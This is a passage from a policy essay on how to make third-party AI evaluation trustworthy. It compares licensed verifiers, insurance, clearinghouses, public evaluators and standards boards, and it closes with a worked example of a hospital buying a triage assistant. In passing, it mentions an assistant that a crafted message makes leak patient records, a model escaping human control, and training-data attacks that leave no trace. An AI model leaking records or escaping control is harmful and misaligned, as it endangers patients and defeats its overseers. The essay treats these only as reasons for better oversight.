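| A certain message makes the assistant reveal patient records | Send the same message to the same version | Very well |
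| The assistant misses 5% of strokes | Run it on other past arrivals whose outcomes the hospital knows | Well, with enough stroke patients |
| The model can complete tasks of a certain length | Repeat the tasks and try new ones | Fairly well, though the choice of tasks affects the result |
| The model will stay under human control | Look for evidence against it | Poorly, because nobody agrees on a measurement |

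The pollution engineers typically arrived ten days after the auditor, when the original smoke was gone, but an AI tester can rerun exactly the same version of a model if the vendor has kept it. Vendor A would have to keep its old versions for this purpose, because re-checking the new model can't show whether the evaluator described the old one honestly.

A second tester also needs enough cases. If an evaluator reports that the assistant misses 5% of strokes and a re-check finds 10%, the difference could easily be chance if each used 20 stroke patients, because they found only one and two missed strokes. With 1,000 patients each, they would have found 50 and 100, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Rare failures therefore need very large tests, and a re-check can't count failures that have never happened.

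The rest of the Gujarat package would probably work less well without a reliable re-check. Duflo and colleagues point out that its parts support one another. For example, if nobody checks an auditor's work, the auditor can simply pocket a higher fee. If a developer neither chose nor paid the evaluator of loss-of-control risk, the evaluator would have less reason to please the developer, but could still be careless or wrong without anyone finding out.

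Random assignment is also harder in AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that all knew how to take a pollution sample, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, and they have different specialities. A lottery could assign an expert in biological weapons to test a model's hacking skills. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to get to know a client. That would suit embedded evaluators, although it would also give them more time to become friends with the developer's staff.

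The evidence from Gujarat therefore applies better to the triage assistant than to the frontier model underneath it. A group of hospitals could pay testers from a shared fund, assign them to products at random, and have a second team repeat some of their work on past patients. The hospitals would learn within months which testers had been reporting too few or too many missed strokes.

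## Arrangements that use expertise and limit self-interest

Any arrangement for using experts has to settle who picks the expert, who pays, who checks the work and who makes the final decision. The hospital group chose and paid its safety consultancy and kept the final decision, but nobody checked the consultancy's work. Anthropic chose and paid Accenture to evaluate it, and can decide for itself what to do about most findings. Most proposals made in 2026 would change only one or two of these four things.

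### Private verifiers with a government licence

Much of the American debate is about independent verification organisations (IVOs). In the basic model, a government sets the safety results it wants and licenses private bodies, which compete to certify that developers achieve those results. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits Gillian Hadfield with developing the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball argued for a version called "private governance", which he likens to bank supervision, and Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters think officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that rules soon go out of date. They argue that private verifiers could learn faster and change their tests without waiting for a legislature.

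Connecticut has gone furthest, in the institute's view. A law it enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A company certified by one of them will be better placed if somebody sues it, but it can still lose. With at most five IVOs to watch, officials should fairly easily notice one that approves everybody.

California's governor signed a similar bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, although the institute's essay reports that it failed. The signed version leaves out the protection from lawsuits that the essay describes, which developers could have earned by meeting a private body's standards. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to decide what an IVO must be able to do. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows one of the agency's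 standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so specialists will advise on the criteria while the state decides them.

A companion law, AB 1405, does more to determine who may do the work. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), from 2029 only auditors on a state register may assess the controls that companies need in order to comply with state law. This is the kind of legal claim to a task that Abbott described. Whether it mainly protects buyers or established auditors will depend on what the state requires of applicants. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both, which was easy because companies were still free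 not to hire an IVO.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, and that Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs.

At the federal level, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its strictest requirements would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Each of these developers would have to retain an IVO for continuous assessment and show it unredacted records. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The developer could then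 demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The IVO would therefore report the risk and an official answerable to the courts would decide how to respond, which is close to the division of labour that Viehoff's argument supports.

The bill is less carefully drafted on what the IVO has to judge. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An IVO may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone planning an attack on that scale, but it has no special skill in deciding how much faster medical research would have to become to justify the danger. An IVO could report the size of the risk and leave the Secretary to weigh it against the benefits.

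Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version still relies on IVOs and would let the government block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards. The new version also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on the subject. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December.

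IVO assessments might not begin until about eighteen months after the bill became law, because the July text gave officials 180 days to write the licensing rules and gave developers up to a year after the first licence to hire an IVO. But the text made good use of scarce testers by letting an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to a specialised group while remaining responsible for the result. A small laboratory that is excellent at testing for biological risks wouldn't have to run a whole assessment.

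### When the developer picks its own verifier

The Institute for Law & AI's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own IVOs, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Under California's law, an IVO may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. This stops developers from tying the fee to a favourable finding, but the IVO still has an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again. Competition between IVOs, which is supposed to improve their methods, could also reward the most lenient one.

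Fathom replies that every IVO would have to apply the same public standard, and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work "does not hold up in the field". An IVO that flattered one client would then risk all its business. The licence conditions would also help. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* says that under the July bill an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if it stopped being so.

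Some invented figures show how much the reply depends on enforcement. Say an IVO has four clients, each worth $5 million a year. If a mild report raises the chance of renewal from 50% to 80%, as in the earlier example, it is worth $1.5 million to the IVO. Revocation would cost it all four contracts, or $20 million. Leniency therefore pays unless the chance of revocation is greater than

$1.5 million / $20 million = 7.5%.

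Officials would have to catch more than about one lenient report in thirteen. They could probably do that for claims about stolen passwords or leaking records by repeating some of the tests. But a claim that a model will stay under human control may be proved wrong only when the model escapes, and revoking a licence then would do little good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that assessors still find it notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what they intend.

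Someone also has to catch bad assessments. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the July bill for neglecting the office that would oversee the IVOs. But under the bill, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. These reports could warn Congress about a general decline in standards, but they would be a slow way to find one bad assessment.

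A government could still license IVOs but assign one to each developer and collect the fee itself. The argument for private verifiers does not depend on developers choosing their own.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

The Institute for Law & AI would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer who wrongly calls a developer safe has to pay for the resulting accident, whereas an auditor would still keep the fee.

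Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $1 billion of insurance, and the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss at least that large. The insurer expects to pay out $10 million a year on average, so it has to charge at least that much. If a new safety measure halves the risk, the insurer's expected payout falls by $5 million a year, and it can offer part of the saving as a discount. The discount gives the developer a financial reason to adopt the measure and the insurer a reason to check that it has. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares this with car insurance, in which insurers reward safe driving and a compulsory policy guarantees victims some compensation.

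An insurer may also have a financial interest in the safety of more people than any one of its customers does. A fire-resistant house protects the houses next to it, but its owner doesn't benefit from that. A company that insures the whole street does benefit, so it has more reason to pay for fire safety, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in a blog post. Similarly, a company that insured twenty hospitals using Vendor A's assistant would gain from a repair that no single hospital thought worth the cost.

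The arrangement works much less well for the largest losses. If the accident in the example would cost $100 billion, the insurer still pays only $1 billion. Halving the risk is worth $500 million a year to society as a whole but only $5 million to the insurer, so the insurer won't offer a discount big enough to pay for a $50 million safety measure, even though it is worth ten times its cost. Lawmakers could require more cover, but beyond some point no insurer could sell it.

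Bad judgement is also hard to detect when losses are rare. If a disaster has a one-in-200 chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores the danger has about a 90% chance of getting through twenty years without one. Its managers would seem competent for most of their careers, and might have retired before a claim arrived.

Insurers also lack information. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how customers govern those models, or whether the controls customers describe exist. They therefore can't tell which customers are the riskiest or whether customers become careless once insured. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed good ways of checking customers' security.

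Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Existing policies cover modest accidents. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a policy for small businesses, and the insurer's example was a chatbot that writes bad installation instructions and causes water damage.

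Insurers would still have to hire evaluators to inspect the model, but the evaluators would be working for an insurer who wants a correct report rather than a developer who wants a mild one. Within a few years, insurers could collect enough claims data to set sensible premiums for products like the triage assistant, which many hospitals use and which will make mistakes every month. They would have no claims data on loss of control, so they would depend on the same uncertain experts as everybody else.

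### A clearinghouse that assigns the work

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes the arrangement closest to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to developers. Auditors would then have no client to please, because the clearinghouse would give them their next job regardless of their previous findings.

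The federation says AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies chose. This slightly overstates the case, because the AI Security Institute also tests models, though only with the developers' consent.

The proposal's weak point is that the fees are opt-in. Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit because a court had ordered it, but a developer that expects a bad result from a neutral auditor could presumably stay out of the clearinghouse and keep hiring its own auditor. Careful developers might join to distinguish themselves, which would give buyers some information, but the public has more to fear from the developers that stay out. Congress could solve this by making membership compulsory, or government buyers could refuse to deal with non-members.

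The federation wants a clearinghouse partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of whoever holds political power. But the clearinghouse would operate under direct government oversight, so it would be exposed to the same political influence. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in 2026, might want to influence which auditor that developer got. A lottery among qualified auditors would be harder to influence, as long as there were enough of them.

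There may currently be too few audit firms for the clearinghouse to assign. The federation also wants the clearinghouse to provide steady funding for new firms, which would increase their number over some years. Until then, each assignment would go either to one of a few busy groups or to a newcomer that needs months to learn the developer's systems.

### Public evaluators and boards that write the methods

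Governments could also do the testing themselves. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three main federal proposals, but they object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The third proposal, the MONITOR Act, would require official approval before a model's release, and IVOs would do the tests.

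Public evaluators don't need to win contracts, though they answer to political superiors. They are also hard to recruit. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction would need several hundred public employees. Many of them would be people whom developers, nonprofits and assurance firms also want to hire, usually at higher pay.

A standards board would need far fewer people. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards for AI audits do harm because inconsistent standards multiply and soon become outdated. They want a permanent board, like those in accounting, to keep revising the methods. They cite ChatGPT, which within a year got a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and make images. Early in 2023, outside programmers built AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry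 out multi-step plans, a use that no earlier audit had tested for.

Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company builds a system as well as the finished product. Drug inspectors visit factories because nobody can tell whether a medicine is safe just by looking at the pill. Similarly, some attacks on a model's training data leave no trace that a tester would notice in the final model. Manheim and colleagues also want people whom AI systems have harmed to help decide what auditors look for. On Estlund's view, this would strengthen the board's authority.

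The paper makes a comparison with medicines, but drug regulation has had its own problems with industry influence. A board also has very little control over who hires the auditor. If Vendor A chooses an assessor who needs its business, an up-to-date method will make the assessor's bias easier to spot, but someone still has to check the assessment for it.

### Certifying people, methods or firms

The UK government has been working on the narrower problem of how a buyer can recognise a competent assessor. It compared three ways of raising the quality of assurance: certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. The comparison did not cover certificates for AI products.

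Certified methods would make services more consistent and might help British firms sell abroad. But approvals under a comparable cybersecurity scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided the scheme was too expensive. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client. Worst of all, certifying a method that experts still dispute would wrongly imply that they agree on it, and an assessor might keep using an outdated method because changing it would mean applying again.

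Accrediting assurance firms is difficult because their work varies widely and accreditors have few standards to use. Officials would struggle to write one set of requirements for both a company that tests models by attacking them and one that reviews governance documents.

The government therefore prefers to start with people, using as a model the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets out what competent workers in that field should know. It accepts that founding a regulated profession immediately might be premature. This seems the right order, because someone with good general training can learn a new test faster than a standards body can approve it. But this approach will still take years, and it would not solve the hospital group's original problem, since certification would not stop a consultant from recommending a monitoring subscription.

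### Rules an evaluator can adopt by itself

An evaluation firm can limit its own conflicts without waiting for a law. The most important rule is to keep assessment separate from repair work. Under this rule the firm loses income and the client loses some time, and the experiment with mock doctors supported it only weakly. A good compromise is for the assessor to hand over every failing test case, so that any competent firm can do the repair.

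Waiting periods between jobs can keep a few staff or many away from an evaluator's work, depending on how the firm writes them. An evaluator with 30 staff might hire six people a year from developers, two from each of three companies. If new staff have to stay off their former employer's evaluations for a year, the firm has 28 people available to evaluate each of those companies. If they have to stay off all evaluations of frontier models, it has 24. In a field this short of people, the narrower rule is better. An evaluator could also take staff off a developer's project on the day they start discussing a job there.

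A firm needs the developer's agreement to obtain publication rights. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, includes terms the firm might ask for, although they apply to a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The developer would have 30 days to publish the auditor's report and could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. These terms would delay publication by a month at most and let readers see where material had been removed. The same text would let developers forbid auditors to take notes or copy documents. That would be a poor term for a firm to accept, because an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

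The July text also bars a developer from hiring an auditor for this purpose if either has a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, but it could audit OpenAI. It is less clear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic counts as a financial interest, but a firm that wanted to be trusted would assume it does.

A firm can name its donors with little work, though some may then prefer to give elsewhere. AEF-1 already calls for evaluators to disclose ties to the developer, and Transluce's yearly percentages are a good model for disclosing donations. Disclosure can make advisers feel freer to exaggerate, so a firm should treat it as a minimum requirement.

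All these arrangements need the same few experts. If a country set up public evaluators, IVOs and a clearinghouse at once, they could end up hiring away each other's best testers. The country would do better to combine the useful parts, for example by having a clearinghouse assign licensed verifiers and a standards board revise the verifiers' methods.

| Arrangement | Who picks the expert | Who pays | Who checks the work | Who makes the final decision |
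|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The developer | An office in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, with its own money at risk | The insurer on cover, the developer on release |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | The developer, unless a law gives someone power to block release |
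| Public evaluators (SAFE AI Act) | The government | The government | Congress and the courts | The Commerce Secretary |
| Audit standards board | Whoever hires the auditor | Whoever hires the auditor | Anyone, using the board's methods | No change |
| Certified assessors (Britain) | The client | The client | The certifying body | The client |

### How the hospital group can take advice and keep the decision

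Most of these arrangements would start too late to help the hospital group, and it would still have to choose a triage assistant itself. It can still protect itself with a contract, some paperwork and the committee that would have to deal with the product anyway.

The committee should write down what it needs before it meets a vendor or a consultant. A consultancy that helps define the need will tend to define it as something the consultancy sells. Suppose the group's records show that triage nurses, working without an assistant, gave too low a priority to 30 of last year's 400 stroke patients. The committee decides to buy an assistant only if it misses 24 or fewer of the same 400. It also limits false alarms, because an assistant that called everybody urgent would miss no strokes. A safety specialist can help make these limits testable, but the committee decides how strict they are.

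Next, the group asks each possible adviser who pays it. Before any meeting, the adviser should return a short form listing any income from either vendor or from the developers of their models, the other services it sells, and any shares its project staff hold or jobs they are discussing. A nonprofit should list its main donors. The group needn't reject every adviser with a conflict of interest, since that might leave nobody, but it should use the answers to decide which claims to accept only with proof.

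The contract should then bar the assessor from selling monitoring, training or repairs for this assistant for, say, two years. The group should expect to pay more for the assessment as a result. On the invented figures used earlier, each report of a problem was worth an extra £100,000 to the consultancy on average. If it reported a problem in half of its assessments, it might now want about £50,000 more per assessment. The old price was low only because the consultancy expected to earn the difference later from clients like this one.

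The first consultancy runs both assistants on the 400 saved cases and on several thousand patients who had not had a stroke. Vendor A's assistant misses 20 strokes and Vendor B's misses 22, a difference too small to show that either is better. Both stay within the limit on false alarms. The consultancy still recommends Vendor A because it costs less and uses a newer model.

For a second opinion, the group hires another firm under the same terms and doesn't show it the first report. Repeating the test is cheap because the cases were saved. But Vendor A has released a new version in the six weeks since the first test, and this one misses 31. The first consultancy reported its figures honestly, but the hospital can no longer buy the version it tested. The second firm recommends Vendor B.

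The committee now has two competent advisers who disagree, but it can decide without counting votes or guessing who is cleverer. It could buy from Vendor A if the vendor agreed to hold back each new version until the hospital had retested it. Vendor A is willing, but the group's two analysts say they can't run a retest every few weeks, which neither consultancy could have known. The committee therefore chooses Vendor B and accepts the higher price.

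The committee then writes down its reasons in a page or two: what each adviser recommended, which evidence the committee relied on, what it decided against and why, and what would change its mind. The record is useful if a patient's family later asks how the hospital chose. Because it shows who decided, it also stops the committee from quietly blaming the consultants.

The whole procedure might take three months longer than accepting the first recommendation. In the tests, the acceptable versions missed eight to ten fewer strokes than the nurses did in a year, so three months without an assistant might mean two or three missed strokes that it would have caught. A group with an urgent problem could shorten the wait by having both firms test in the same week. A small clinic that can't afford two firms could ask a larger hospital for its record and then try the assistant on a few dozen of its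 own cases, which would reveal a gross failure but not a small difference.

Six months after the purchase, the committee compares the assistant's results with what each adviser predicted. If the first consultancy correctly warned that Vendor B's older model would overlook patients who report only dizziness, the group has learned something about the consultancy that it could not have learned from a certificate, and should probably hire the firm again.
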